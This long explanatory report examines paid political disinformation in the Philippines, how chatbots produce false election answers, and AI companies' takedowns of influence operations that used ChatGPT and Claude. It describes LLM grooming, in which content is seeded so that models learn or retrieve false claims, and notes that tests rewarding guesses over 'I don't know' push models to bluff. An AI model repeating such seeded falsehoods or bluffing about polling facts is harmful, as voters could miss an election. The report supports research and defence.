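# Language model falsehoods and election integrity where disinformation is a paid industry

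## How do paid disinformation and language model errors meet in an election?

Disinformation is false or misleading content that people spread to deceive. In the Philippines and several other countries, producing it for elections is ordinary paid work, and advertising and public relations professionals run much of the trade. Firms can use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write deceptive content. Voters can also ask these models about candidates, rules and dates, often in languages for which developers have less text and fewer tests. Either use can leave a voter with a false belief on election day, but the causes differ, so a measure that works against one may do nothing about the other.

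### Terms

In an invented example, a popular Facebook page announces a week before a national election that the Commission on Elections (Comelec), which runs Philippine elections, has moved voting in one province from Monday to Tuesday. Comelec has not changed the date. The page's owner knows this and hopes that a rival's supporters will stay home on Monday, so the post is disinformation. A schoolteacher who believes the post and forwards it to her family's group chat is spreading misinformation, because she doesn't mean to deceive anyone. The two differ only in intent, which outsiders can rarely observe.

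If the page's owner and some partners hide who is behind the claim, they are running an influence operation, an organised attempt to sway public opinion while concealing its source. If three of them operate forty accounts that pose as local residents and repeat the claim, platforms call this coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning accounts that work together while misleading others about who they are. Because that label describes conduct, a platform can remove the forty accounts without ruling on which day the province votes. If a candidate's campaign paid a firm to arrange this, it is also disinformation for hire, which is covert political deception produced for clients by paid professionals, who may not care who wins.

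*Disinformation-for-hire*, an article from the Center for International Media Assistance (CIMA), counts more than 65 private companies in 48 countries that have begun to offer disinformation services since 2018. The real number is probably higher, because the count can include only firms that somebody has exposed. Buyers also don't need to hire a full-service agency. *Disinformation-as-a-Service* (2026), a study written with European police forces in mind, examined more than 25 marketplaces on the open web and 15 on the dark web, and found sellers offering engagement, amplification and targeting separately.

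### How a chatbot produces an answer

Suppose the schoolteacher has doubts and asks a chatbot which day her province votes. The chatbot's answer depends on several stages of engineering, most of them finished long before she asked, and each stage can introduce a wrong date.

Developers first collect and clean a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. They use it to train a neural network, a mathematical system whose internal connections a training program adjusts whenever its output is wrong. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The resulting base model captures patterns in text but contains no list of verified facts. It may therefore repeat a mistake that many people have written, which researchers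 call an imitative falsehood. The training text also stops at some date, so the base model has no information about later Comelec decisions.

A subtler source of error would remain even if every sentence in the training text were true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace it to a simpler task, that of sorting statements into valid and invalid. They imagine a test made up half of true statements from the training text and half of randomly chosen plausible errors, and they use the language model itself as the sorter: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. They then prove a lower bound:

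error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of plausible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, and the paper argues that it is small after pre-training. The middle term is small for dates, since a birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. That leaves roughly twice the sorting error, which is high when facts follow no pattern. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

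Some polling dates are easier for a model to learn than others. The Philippine constitution sets national elections for the second Monday of May unless a law provides otherwise, and many pages repeat the date, so a model has both a rule and plenty of examples to learn from. The date of a special vote in one municipality, or the location of a polling place, may appear on a single page. This suggests that models will make more errors about local details, which voters are also likely to need.

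In the next stage, post-training, developers train the base model further on chosen examples and reward outputs that human raters prefer. These methods reduce falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. But they criticize the tests that developers then try to do well on. Most of these give one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. When they asked an open model in May 2025 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

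Human raters can introduce a different bias. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that raters prefer responses that agree with them. A model tuned on such ratings may accept whatever a question assumes. "Why did Comelec move the vote to Tuesday?" is riskier than "When is the vote?" because it assumes that the vote was moved to Tuesday.

Many chatbots built on these models now use retrieval, which means they fetch web pages when a user asks a question and base the answer on them. Retrieval is the main remedy for old training text, and it can help a great deal with a question about dates if the search finds Comelec's own notice. But the search can also find last year's notice, or the page with the false claim. The danger is greatest in a data void, a topic with so little reliable text that poor sources dominate the results.

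Many products also include a safeguard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or responses safe or harmful so that the system can block the harmful ones. It is usually designed to catch content such as threats or instructions for making weapons. A polite sentence with the wrong polling day will normally pass, because the classifier processes it in much the same way as one with the right day. The filter can also make the opposite mistake, and if it blocks a harmless question because it mentions an election, the schoolteacher goes back to Facebook for her answer.

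Researchers disagree about how far developers can remove these errors. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of false output across all possible inputs, and contrasts it with findings by Kadavath and colleagues that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. The proof matters less for elections than it might seem, because voters' practical questions about when, where and with what documents to vote are few and predictable. A developer could test the model on those questions in advance or send users straight to the election commission.

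### Filipino, Taglish and the other languages

The schoolteacher might ask her question in any of several languages. *FilBench* (Miranda, Aco and colleagues, 2025), a set of language model tests for the Philippines, counts more than 185 languages in the country and describes Filipino as a standardised form of Tagalog. Whether the two are separate languages is contested. The state's language commission treats them as separate, while *Batayan* (Montalan, Layacan and colleagues, 2025), another Filipino test set, uses the names interchangeably. The 1987 constitution makes Filipino the national language, as the news site Rappler notes in a history of language policy. Filipino and English are the official languages, and the regional languages have auxiliary official status in their own regions.

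For the 2020 census, enumerators asked which language the members of each household generally spoke at home, so the official figures are counts of households, not speakers. The table gives the largest groups from the Philippine Statistics Authority's *Tagalog is the language generally spoken in 10.52 million households*. The last column roughly converts each count to people by multiplying it by the national average of 4.1 people per household (Philippine Statistics Authority, 2022), though household size varies by region.

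| Language at home, 2020 | Households | Share of households | Approximate people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagalog | 10.52 million | 39.9% | 43 million |
| Bisaya | 4.21 million | 16.0% | 17 million |
| Hiligaynon (Ilonggo) | 1.93 million | 7.3% | 8 million |
| Ilocano | 1.86 million | 7.1% | 8 million |
| Cebuano | 1.72 million | 6.5% | 7 million |
| Bikol | 1.03 million | 3.9% | 4 million |
| Waray | 0.70 million | 2.6% | 3 million |

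Many Cebuano speakers call their language "Bisaya", so the two rows partly cover the same language. Together they come to about 24 million people, not far from the 28 million Cebuano speakers that Miranda and colleagues report. The census question also leaves out second languages. Montalan and colleagues put Filipino at over 80 million speakers, which makes sense only if that includes the many people who speak something else at home.

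Even so, researchers class Filipino as a low-resource language. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) found that papers use the term to mean a lack of money, of trained people, of data and tools, or of a community's say over the technology built for it. For chatbots, the useful sense is a language with little digital text and few tests or tools for training and checking models, however many people speak it. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) put English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, and its *Usage of Tagalog as content language broken down by web servers* (2026) put Tagalog at less than 0.1% in September. These surveys count websites rather than posts, so they leave out the social media pages where much Filipino writing appears. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that current systems still perform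 worse in languages that are less common in their training data.

Much of that writing is in Taglish, the everyday mixture of Tagalog and English, which some linguists regard as the country's real common language. The false claim about polling day might circulate as "Na-move daw ang election sa Tuesday", meaning "The election has reportedly been moved to Tuesday". The first word attaches a Tagalog prefix to an English verb. The second, "daw", marks the claim as hearsay, so a translation that omits it presents a rumour as fact.

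### Platforms and elections in the Philippines

Political deception on social media took hold early in the Philippines. Rodrigo Duterte won the presidency in 2016 with a campaign that ran largely online, at first to save money because he had no national party machine. A Facebook executive later called the country "patient zero" of the global misinformation epidemic. In *The Political Trolling Industry in Duterte's Philippines*, the media scholar Jonathan Corpus Ong draws on interviews with people who did the work to argue that political trolling predates Duterte, grew out of advertising and public relations, and serves clients across the political spectrum. The country held midterm elections in 2019, elected Ferdinand Marcos Jr. president in 2022, and held midterms again in May 2025. The constitution bars Marcos from running in the next presidential election, due in May 2028.

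Filipino voters get much of their news from a few platforms. A government survey found that two in three people aged ten or over used the internet in 2024, though only 48.8% of households had access at home, according to Newsbytes.PH's *PH Internet access and usage soared in 2024*. The fact-checking organisation Vera Files, citing the 2026 Digital News Report, says 66% of Filipinos watch news video on Facebook, up from 58% a year earlier, and 36% watch it on TikTok, up from 30%. Trust is much lower than use, with 19% trusting news on social media and 15% trusting answers from AI chatbots, compared with about 20% worldwide. The chatbot figure doesn't measure how many people use chatbots despite distrusting them, but Facebook use suggests that distrust does not keep people away.

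### The seller's tool and the voter's source

A firm that sells disinformation can use a language model to write false posts to order. It wants posts that are cheap, quick to produce, and sound as if a local wrote them. The model's own factual errors don't help the firm, and a model that made none would suit it better, because correct street names and party histories make an invented polling date easier to believe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes real-world use of AI for manipulation as documented but not yet widespread.

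A chatbot can give a voter a false answer without anyone intending it. The proof by Kalai and colleagues that language models produce errors assumes error-free training text, so voters would get some wrong answers even in a country with no disinformation industry. A chatbot could still give an outdated polling date if every troll farm in Manila closed. Making chatbots perfectly truthful would not put the disinformation firms out of business either.

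The evidence also turns up in different places. A firm's posts have to reach an audience, so investigators can collect the accounts, timestamps and repeated phrases. A chatbot's answer appears on one person's screen and in the company's logs. Outsiders can learn about it only by asking the same questions repeatedly in the same languages, since the answers vary.

Each problem could still make the other worse. The firm's page about Tuesday voting may end up in a chatbot's training data or among the pages it retrieves. The chatbot may then restate the claim in a neutral tone and show the partisan source only as a small link, or not at all. Some operators may intend this, publishing large amounts of content so that language models will learn or retrieve it, a practice known as LLM grooming. For it to work, web crawlers or search engines have to be able to reach the content, which rules out private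 group chats and probably a good deal of short video. The content also needs little competition from reliable pages. A mayoral race that voters discuss in Waray is therefore a better target than a presidential race that every national newspaper covers in English. In the other direction, a firm could find a chatbot's mistake about polling day and pay its network to circulate a screenshot.

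## How does the business of political disinformation work?

A campaign that wants to spread a false claim about polling day needs a plan, accounts that people already follow, and enough likes and shares to make the claim look popular. In the Philippines, different people usually supply each of these, and most of them have another job, such as working in an advertising agency or a politician's office, or running a popular joke page from home.

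Much of what outsiders know about paid political disinformation in the Philippines comes from fieldwork that Jonathan Corpus Ong and the communication scholar Jason Cabañes did from December 2016 to December 2017 and first reported in 2018. They found professionals who ran online campaigns for Filipino politicians with methods from their day jobs. They found no evidence of the "digital sweatshops" they had gone looking for, offices full of low-paid workers doing outsourced political tasks.

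### Twenty interviews in Manila

For *When Disinformation Studies Meets Production Studies* (2019), Ong and Cabañes interviewed 20 producers of political disinformation for 90 to 120 minutes each: six advertising and public relations strategists, five influencers with anonymous accounts, and nine operators of fake accounts. They started with personal contacts who had worked on political campaigns, and the strategists they met introduced them to lower-level workers. They also observed more than 20 public Facebook groups, Facebook pages and Twitter accounts from several political camps. Some participants showed them fake accounts and shared the passwords.

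This access let the researchers check what people said against what they did. Aisa, a 29-year-old strategist, said her firm never used fake news for a mayoral candidate but relied on "supplemental accounts". These turned out to be Facebook pages that posed as independent local news and planted memes promoting the candidate.

The researchers found participants through a chain of introductions, which tends to produce a sample of people who know one another, and managers chose which subordinates the researchers met. Twenty interviews also can't show how large the industry is. Most of the fake account operators in the study worked on politicians' own staff, and the researchers had not yet formally interviewed freelancers or people in call-centre-style offices. The evidence is therefore thinnest for the workers who most resemble the popular image of a troll farm. Informants withheld details of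 the financing, and outsiders can't check their accounts because the researchers promised anonymity, without which nobody would have talked.

### Strategists, influencers and fake account operators

The strategists usually hold senior jobs in small local agencies, because many multinational ones forbid contracts with politicians. A strategist writes the communications plan, manages the budget, recruits the team and reports to the client. None disclosed a fee, but Dom, a creative director in her 40s, met the researchers in a luxury apartment in Manila's business district. The strategists tended to describe their work as a game or a television plot. Grace compared herself to a character in *Game of Thrones* who secretly arranges the death of a king. Rachel thought online work was cleaner than her company's older practice of paying journalists to plant or remove stories.

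The influencers turn the plan into posts. Their accounts have between 50,000 and two million followers, according to Ong. The accounts mostly carry jokes, celebrity gossip or inspirational quotes, with paid material mixed in and never labelled. One person typically runs three to six of them. Pay depends on reach and engagement, so an influencer whose post goes viral earns more than a teammate, and may also get the latest iPhone or a meeting with a celebrity. Several proudly recalled working overnight in a five-star hotel suite.

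Influencers justified political jobs as similar to the work they already did for brands. Companies check the tone and content of the posts they pay for, but Ong and Cabañes found that politicians neither approved the posts nor read the reports afterwards. Dessa, aged 30, said brands wanted positive messages, whereas attacks were normal in work for a politician. Georgina, who managed other influencers, observed that influencers who were real fans of a candidate wrote 30 to 50 posts a day, while the others wrote about five.

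The fake account operators create the appearance of a crowd. They post prepared text on a schedule, like and share the influencers' posts, and keep supporters' groups active with greetings and arguments. Freelancers earn a day rate for a set number of posts or comments, while junior employees in a politician's office often get no extra pay. Risa, a 26-year-old law student, had worked for a mayoral candidate whose chief of staff ran two fake accounts and expected new graduates to do the same. Refusing would have looked like a failure of *pakikisama*, getting along with others. Her colleagues attracted 500 friends each with fake profiles of women in bikinis, but Risa's account had 20, and the researchers suspected that she had sabotaged it.

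Operators mostly said they did the work for money, and Ong adds that many described pressure or harassment from bosses and clients. Nobody at any level admitted to being a troll. Strategists said they only stretched the truth, and influencers blamed unnamed others or the candidate's real supporters.

### From a client's brief to a trending hashtag

Together, the interviews cover each step, though they don't follow one client throughout. A politician arrives with a problem, such as a scandal or an election three years away, and the strategist turns it into campaign objectives. Some clients take little interest after that. Rachel once drafted the objectives for a veteran politician's presidential campaign, and he left all of it to her.

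Next the strategist looks for a message that fits what people already feel. Grace's example was the hashtag #NasaanAngPangulo ("Where is the president?"), which attacked Benigno Aquino III, Duterte's predecessor. She thought it worked because many Filipinos already felt that Aquino disappeared after major disasters.

The strategist then chooses accounts to carry the message. An attack needs aggressive accounts, such as one on Twitter whose name means "Kill them with fright" and whose cover photo showed a gun pointing at the viewer. On Facebook, a strategist may invent a persona and write a manual describing her background, routines, personality and politics, so that several operators can run the account in shifts. Dom did this for a persona who was supposed to be a classy, well-educated young woman, but one operator broke character by posting a beach photo with the ungrammatical caption "I'm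 so relax".

On launch day the influencers post the hashtag at an agreed hour, each in their own style. Georgina did this with a team of ten. Their followers, some fake but most real, repost it, and the hashtag climbs Twitter's list of trending topics. To win one client, Grace told him to go online at six in the evening. He watched her hashtag trend worldwide and hired her. The larger aim is news coverage, since journalists often report what is trending.

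A rival can disrupt a campaign's hashtag by what Ong and Cabañes call signal scrambling. The rival's influencers promote near-copies of the hashtag, with a letter swapped for a number, so that supporters split between versions and none trends.

Strategists lose some control once the posts are out. Influencers earn more when their posts get more engagement, so they have a reason to be more offensive than the plan requires. In one case, a team planned a coordinated attack on a politician, and an influencer made a racist meme about his dark skin that went viral. The strategist complained that the team had "gone too far". The researchers thought she worried more that the public would sympathize with the politician than about the racism.

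By this point most of the people spreading the message are unpaid and many believe it, so in the terms set out earlier, the disinformation has become misinformation. A platform that looks for coordinated inauthentic behaviour can catch the operators and perhaps the influencers, but it has no grounds to remove the sincere supporters who give the campaign most of its reach.

In 2017, five years before the release of ChatGPT, the strategists saw little use for automated accounts. One called bots "stupid and obvious" and thought they could not inspire anybody to respond. She preferred writers who knew the current jokes and slang.

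### Four ways to organise the work

After the 2019 midterms, Ong and Cabañes expanded their earlier account in *Politics and Profit in the Fake News Factory* (2019), a report for NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga that sets out four work models. They observed three themselves and took the fourth, the state-sponsored model, from press investigations. They argue that distributed work gives clients and strategists plausible deniability, and the last column of the table applies that idea to each model.

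| Model | Who pays | Who does the work | Who can deny knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored | The government | A lead strategist and writers under the chief of communications, with partisan commentators and fans spreading the message | The president, by calling the commentators and fans volunteers |
| In-house staff | The government if the politician is in office; the politician or donors if not | The chief of staff and administrative employees | The politician, by blaming the staff |
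| Advertising and PR | A politician, party or donor | Strategists, influencers and fake account operators on short projects | The client, and often the strategist, who can blame the influencers |
| Clickbait | Online advertising systems such as Google AdSense, and later political clients | Researchers, writers and social media managers | Politicians who benefit from stories they did not order |

The models overlap, and a politician's office may use several at once. The in-house model was the most common the researchers saw. It needs no firm and little extra money, and taxpayers fund the salaries when the politician is in office. *Influence Operations as Brokerage* (Gaw, Agonos and colleagues, 2025), a study of the 2022 election, instead describes the advertising model as dominant during campaigns. Both could be right if offices run a few fake accounts all year and hire professionals at election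 time, but nobody has a count that would settle the question.

In the clickbait model, political deception can begin without a political client. Twinmark Media Enterprises, a Philippine digital marketing company, started with celebrity gossip, much of it copied. During the 2016 campaign, its staff noticed that stories favouring Duterte drew far more clicks than stories about his rivals, so they wrote more of them. The company paid celebrities and pro-Duterte influencers to repost its headlines. It pitched its services to politicians only later. Ong and Cabañes estimate that it may have earned up to 400 million pesos (about €7 million) in advertising revenue over four years. Its writers, often new journalism graduates, earned about 13,000 pesos (€229) a month, and some other staff earned as little as €106. Just before the 2019 campaign, Facebook removed the company's 220 pages and 73 accounts,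 along with 29 Instagram accounts. Facebook cited spam and misrepresentation, so it did not have to rule on whether any story was true.

Freelance specialists also sell their services to campaigns. Some hackers take rivals' websites offline, and some journalists accept envelopes of cash to run a story or drop one. Search specialists pay the owners of popular websites to link to a politician's page, which raises its position in Google's results. These paid links matter more now that chatbots use retrieval, because a chatbot is more likely to find a page that ranks well.

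### Why the lone troll is the wrong picture

Ong and Cabañes trace the methods of political disinformation to commercial marketing, and so reject the portrayal, common in news coverage, of the troll as a hateful individual or a brainwashed fan. Grace developed her hashtag techniques while promoting a telecommunications brand and celebrity events. The competitive pay scale and much of the vocabulary followed influencers' corporate contracts. When Grace justified her staff budget to politicians, she called fake account operators "digital support workers". Since such teams work for all sides, exposing one operator or defeating one candidate leaves the trade intact. Ong and Cabañes therefore want rules for campaign spending and industry conduct more than rules about speech.

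They mostly blame the strategists, who have the most power and benefit most, but they don't excuse the workers. They also think insecure employment makes recruitment easy. The Philippines has many educated young people with good digital skills whose jobs offer low status and poor long-term prospects.

In their 2022 study, Gaw and colleagues also found consultants with public relations and marketing connections directing teams of lower-paid staff. Their six field researchers had connections in governance and business outsourcing as well as marketing, which helps answer the objection that researchers who recruit through advertising contacts are bound to find advertising people in charge. The team also confirmed that its informants had received regular pay.

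The interviews show convincingly how commercial techniques passed into politics, but it is harder to establish that the advertising industry caused the market for disinformation. Most countries have advertising agencies, and not all of them have a market like this one, so the industry can't be the whole cause. Demand from politicians also matters. Philippine candidates mostly come from elite families and differ little in ideology, so they compete mainly on image and have good reason to hire people who market consumer products.

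### Pay, platforms and influencers since 2019

By the 2019 Philippine midterms, campaigns were turning to "micro-influencers" with 10,000 to 100,000 followers, GMA News reported from a study by Ong, Ross Tapsell and Nicole Curato. In *Chasing the Wind?*, Lanuza, Sanchez and Berizo (2026) attribute the change to pressure on platforms and officials to act against the most prominent partisan accounts. Smaller accounts are harder to trace, and a campaign that loses one can easily replace it.

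Gaw et al. (2025) identified 1,425 influencer accounts on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and TikTok that campaigned covertly in the 2022 Philippine elections. Their rough estimate of the cost is $10.9 million if candidates paid retainers, or $27 million if they paid per post. The estimate first appeared in *Political Economy of Covert Influence Operations in the 2022 Philippine Elections* (Gaw, Bunquin and colleagues, 2023), and Rappler gives it in pesos as 600 million to 1.5 billion. This spending fell outside candidates' declared campaign expenses, according to VERA Files' *The power and cost of socmed influencers in the 2022 elections*.

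These figures are estimates. Lanuza and colleagues mapped the accounts by hand and asked influencers and campaign managers about rates, and they note that they had to rely on guarded answers and incomplete official data. The growth in spending is also uncertain. The Influence Industry Project's *Influence Campaigns in the Philippines* compares the 1.5 billion pesos with an Oxford Internet Institute estimate of $200,000 for Duterte's social media campaign in 2016. But the first figure covers influencers for many candidates and the second covers one candidate's campaign, so the comparison is a poor measure of the rate of growth.

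In interviews with Gaw and colleagues, eight leaders and 14 staff of covert campaigns in 2022 described a more standardised business. The politician's representative appoints a leader, who runs small teams that have no contact with the client. One troll manager started with 50 accounts, which he registered with separate SIM cards and tracked in a spreadsheet. He created new accounts at intervals so that Facebook would not notice, and valued 500 of them at about 100,000 pesos. Some leaders guaranteed clients an agreed number of likes, shares and comments.

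Pay arrangements varied with the client. Some workers signed temporary contracts and drew a salary under an official job title, while others had nothing in writing. A strategist described setting up a fake agency to stand between the politician and the attack work, and dissolving it afterwards. An investigator tracing the money after the election might find only a defunct company.

The same study reports a shift from attacks towards praise. One team made a video presenting its candidate as the second coming of Manuel Quezon, a revered former president whom he happened to resemble. The shift may be real, but praise is also easier to admit to in an interview, and attacks certainly continued. Lanuza and colleagues describe satirical videos in which Imee Marcos, the sister of Ferdinand Marcos Jr., and her friends mocked a character named Len-Len, an obvious reference to his opponent, Leni Robredo.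 The skits played on years of false stories about Robredo without necessarily repeating any of them, and fact-checkers have little to correct in a joke that makes no claim.

For the 2025 midterms, Lanuza and colleagues spent six months on fieldwork in places including Laoag, the Marcos family's home territory in the north. There, groups of local vloggers had taken over the advertising firm's role, managing sponsorships and campaign partnerships. Such groups can also share out jobs and help set prices. The same person might be a civic volunteer, a lifestyle vlogger and a paid endorser. Payment came as cash, favours or Facebook Stars, a digital gift that viewers can send to creators. The researchers searched Facebook's public ad library for records of this spending but found little of use, because most sponsored posts ran through personal or entertainment pages not registered as political.

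The people who spread disinformation in Laoag were motivated only partly by money, and their shared loyalty to the Marcoses let them coordinate without contracts. The Influence Industry Project similarly describes pro-Duterte activity in 2025 as partly organized machinery and partly genuine support. Rules that target firms and their invoices would miss much of this activity.

### Indonesia, India and China

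Indonesia offers the closest comparison. *Organisation and funding of social media propaganda* draws on 78 interviews with the country's paid online promoters, known as buzzers. It found flexible, temporary networks that political and economic elites set up and funded. Inside Indonesia's *The threat of cyber troops* explains that the researchers analysed online conversations with network software, then traced the people behind them. Ong and Cabañes worked in the other direction, from the advertising business to the accounts. Both approaches found loose teams doing short-term work for wealthy clients, so the resemblance is probably not a product of the method.

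The Indonesian trade has different roots, which Inside Indonesia's *Election campaigns and cyber troops* traces to the volunteers who promoted Joko Widodo, later president, in the 2012 race for governor of Jakarta. They campaigned for him again in 2014, and covert operations intensified in the 2019 elections. Buzzers also work on government policy between elections, including the response to COVID-19 and a disputed labour law. The Influence Industry Project's *Transformative Working-Class Labor in Indonesia's Political Influence Operations* describes a pyramid of accounts much like the Manila hierarchy, and reports that buzzers' work often includes harassing opponents.

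Political parties have a larger role in India than in the Philippines. The media scholar Sahana Udupa, whose work Lanuza and colleagues cite, uses the term "shadow politics" for a campaign with an official and an unofficial stream, in which the party can draw on many kinds of outside influencers. Philippine parties are too weak to run campaigns this way, so individual politicians hire their own teams. In China, the state pays the so-called fifty-cent army to pose as ordinary supporters. Ong cites research by Rongbin Han which found that fixed instructions and pay by quantity made these posts easy to spot. Influencers in Manila earn more when a post attracts a response, which gives them a strong reason to sound natural.

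Disinformation operations in both the Philippines and Indonesia use layered teams and hide their sponsors. This kind of sideline work isn't confined to the internet. Ong notes that "serial callers" to radio talk shows in Kenya and Uganda preceded today's political bloggers and influencers. The Philippines is more distinctive in that advertising professionals play a leading role and teams easily serve opposing camps.

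Global surveys can hide these differences. Ong and Cabañes complain that the Oxford Internet Institute's 2017 inventory of organised social media manipulation named Duterte's party as the only Philippine participant. The inventory relied on news reports, and journalists had written mostly about Duterte, so it missed everybody else.

### Does disinformation decide Philippine elections?

In *Read 'Architects of Networked Disinformation'* (2022), the columnist Filomeno Sta. Ana argues that propaganda works mainly on people whose existing beliefs it suits. Many liberal Filipinos blamed disinformation for Ferdinand Marcos Jr.'s victory in 2022, an explanation that Sta. Ana, though on the losing side himself, found too shallow. Duterte's supporters had real grievances against an elite that had done little for them, and calling them stupid made matters worse. Sta. Ana thought fact-checking and exposing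 trolls had failed because they did not address the causes.

The research on the industry gives some support to this view. None of the interviews shows that a campaign changed a vote. Strategists measure success in likes, shares and trending hashtags, some of which they manufacture, and they have an interest in telling clients that the product works. Politicians' spending is also weak evidence that it works, since those in the earlier study did not read the reports. Clients in 2022 seem to have asked for more proof, but they still received largely engagement figures. Philippine candidates also win votes through family alliances, local patronage and vote buying, which have nothing to do with Facebook.

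In 2025 the Marcos and Duterte camps were attacking each other online across the Philippines, with allegations of drug use on one side and of loyalty to China on the other. Lanuza and colleagues found that people in Laoag did not simply accept these stories. Many already had their own explanation, and treated Imee Marcos's public criticism of her brother, the president, as *away pamilya*, a family quarrel. She remained the city's top choice for senator, while other candidates allied with Duterte did poorly.

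On the other side, Shorenstein Center and Internews' *Parallel Public Spheres* (2022) emphasises disinformation's cumulative effect over many years and argues that the main result in 2022 was two separate information ecosystems, each tied to a hardened political identity. The rehabilitation of the Marcos name fits this account. Ong and Cabañes had already found separate teams competing to impress one prominent political family with flattering versions of its history. One team made a documentary-style YouTube series that its producer described as based on "truths, but slightly fudged". If such material slowly changed what people believed about the past, a study of a campaign's final weeks would miss the effect. It would also be very hard to separate from the effects of family memory, regional loyalty and disappointment with later governments.

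The sceptics are right that nobody has shown that disinformation is why Marcos or Duterte won. It could plausibly influence political beliefs more slowly, but nobody knows by how much. This dispute is about persuasion, though, and some falsehoods can harm an election without changing which candidate anyone supports. A voter who wrongly believes that the election has moved to Tuesday can miss the vote while still supporting the same candidate. In a close mayoral race, a few hundred such voters could change the result.

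## What do disinformation firms use language models for?

Firms that sell political deception use language models mostly for routine work, such as short comments, rewritten news stories, client pitches and progress reports. Nearly all the evidence comes from AI companies, which can see what users type into their products and sometimes publish case studies after banning the users involved. One published case, from the Philippines, closely resembles the disinformation trade that Ong and Cabañes found in Manila years before ChatGPT existed.

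### Operation High Five

In June 2025 OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts for generating comments about Philippine politics in bulk. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) connects the activity to Comm&Sense Inc., a commercial marketing company. The company's own web page, *Numbers Don’t Tell the Whole Story—We Do*, describes it as a public relations agency that has worked in the Philippines since 2005. OpenAI named the operation "High Five" after its five TikTok channels, many emojis and cheerful tone.

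The user first gave ChatGPT social media posts about political events, especially those involving President Marcos, and asked it to suggest themes for replies. The user then requested large batches of comments on each theme, in English and Taglish, usually no more than ten words long. Finally, the user had ChatGPT write pitches and statistical analyses of the campaign, which OpenAI thinks were for a current client and possible future ones. A minority of the output was ordinary commercial marketing, as one would expect from a PR firm with several clients.

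The comments praised Marcos or criticised Vice President Sara Duterte, his running mate in 2022 and by then his opponent. Some called her "Princess Fiona", possibly after the character in *Shrek*. OpenAI describes partisan remarks that were deceptive about who was speaking, and gives no example of a false claim, about voting or anything else, that a fact-checker could test.

The five TikTok channels began posting in mid-February 2025, as the campaign for the May midterms started. They carried the same videos with different captions, and dozens of other accounts posted the generated comments underneath. Those accounts had no videos, followed nobody and typically had ten followers or fewer. On Facebook, accounts probably created in mid-December 2024, most of them with no friends, replied to news reports by mainstream outlets. OpenAI saw no sign that the outlets were involved.

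Nobody has established who paid. OpenAI refers only to a "presumed current client", and a campaign, a donor or an ally hoping to please Marcos could have paid for the comments in his favour. OpenAI also states the connection to Comm&Sense without giving its evidence, so outsiders can't check it. The *Philippine Daily Inquirer* asked the company for comment but had no answer when it published *OpenAI bans PH users behind pro-gov't drive* (Cabalza, 2025). OpenAI believes the same user tried several times to return after the bans.

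High Five used ChatGPT for the work that junior fake account operators do in the Manila hierarchy, and for some of the strategist's paperwork. ChatGPT didn't replace the influencers, whose established followings gave earlier campaigns most of their real audience, and High Five's results suggest that it badly needed them.

### How far did the comments travel?

The operation posted at least thousands of comments. None of those OpenAI found online reached ten replies, likes or shares, and most drew no response. In the prompts, the user described the aim on Facebook as flooding the comment sections. The operation generated several hundred comments on one ABS-CBN News report, but the post drew about 23,000, so readers would have seen mostly other people's comments.

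The TikTok channels appeared more popular, with 6,000 to 12,000 followers each. Views of their videos ranged from under 100 to over a million. OpenAI advises caution about these numbers because much of the activity around the channels was fake, and views are easy to buy.

OpenAI placed High Five in Category 2 of the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an influence operation spreads. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, proposed it in 2020, before he joined OpenAI, so that investigators could compare operations using public data as soon as the posts appeared. The categories are as follows:

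| Category | How far the operation spreads |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Into mainstream media |
| 5 | Through celebrities or other prominent people who repeat it |
| 6 | Far enough to prompt a policy response or a call to violence |

High Five was on two platforms, but OpenAI found little evidence that real people picked up or widely shared its content.

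*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* points out that the scale works less well for an operation that doesn't need a large audience. A false polling date that circulates in one town's Facebook group would be Category 1, even if it kept several hundred people from voting. A low category is therefore only partly reassuring for local elections.

### What other sellers have built

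Some commercial operators use models to decide how fake accounts behave, as well as to write their posts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an "influence-as-a-service" business that ran more than 100 automated accounts on Twitter/X and Facebook for clients in several countries. The operator used Claude, Anthropic's model, to maintain a political persona for each account and write its replies. The operator also used Claude to decide whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a post, depending on what the client wanted. In Manila in 2017, workers who were paid by the day and followed a manual made these decisions.

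Anthropic reports that the accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users, but this figure doesn't measure how many of them replied or took an interest. No post went viral, and the operator apparently preferred to promote moderate positions steadily over a long period. The clients' narratives resembled those of state campaigns, but Anthropic could not confirm that any state was involved.

In two of the nine influence cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an advertising or marketing firm ran the operation alongside its commercial work. Anthropic traced one network to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The network had about 70 invented news sites, each with a matching X account, and more than 250 other accounts that commented on the stories. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The network sometimes rewrote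 the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences, which is more consistent with a business serving several clients than with a group promoting its own beliefs. It reached Category 2, and most of the articles had almost no readers that Anthropic could observe.

A Kenyan case is closer to High Five. One operator used Claude to produce tweets in batches of 50 that praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices and claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The operator also used the same template for retail brands, a mix of political and commercial work also seen in Manila. Anthropic found no evidence that the Kenyan government was involved, and rated the operation Category 1.

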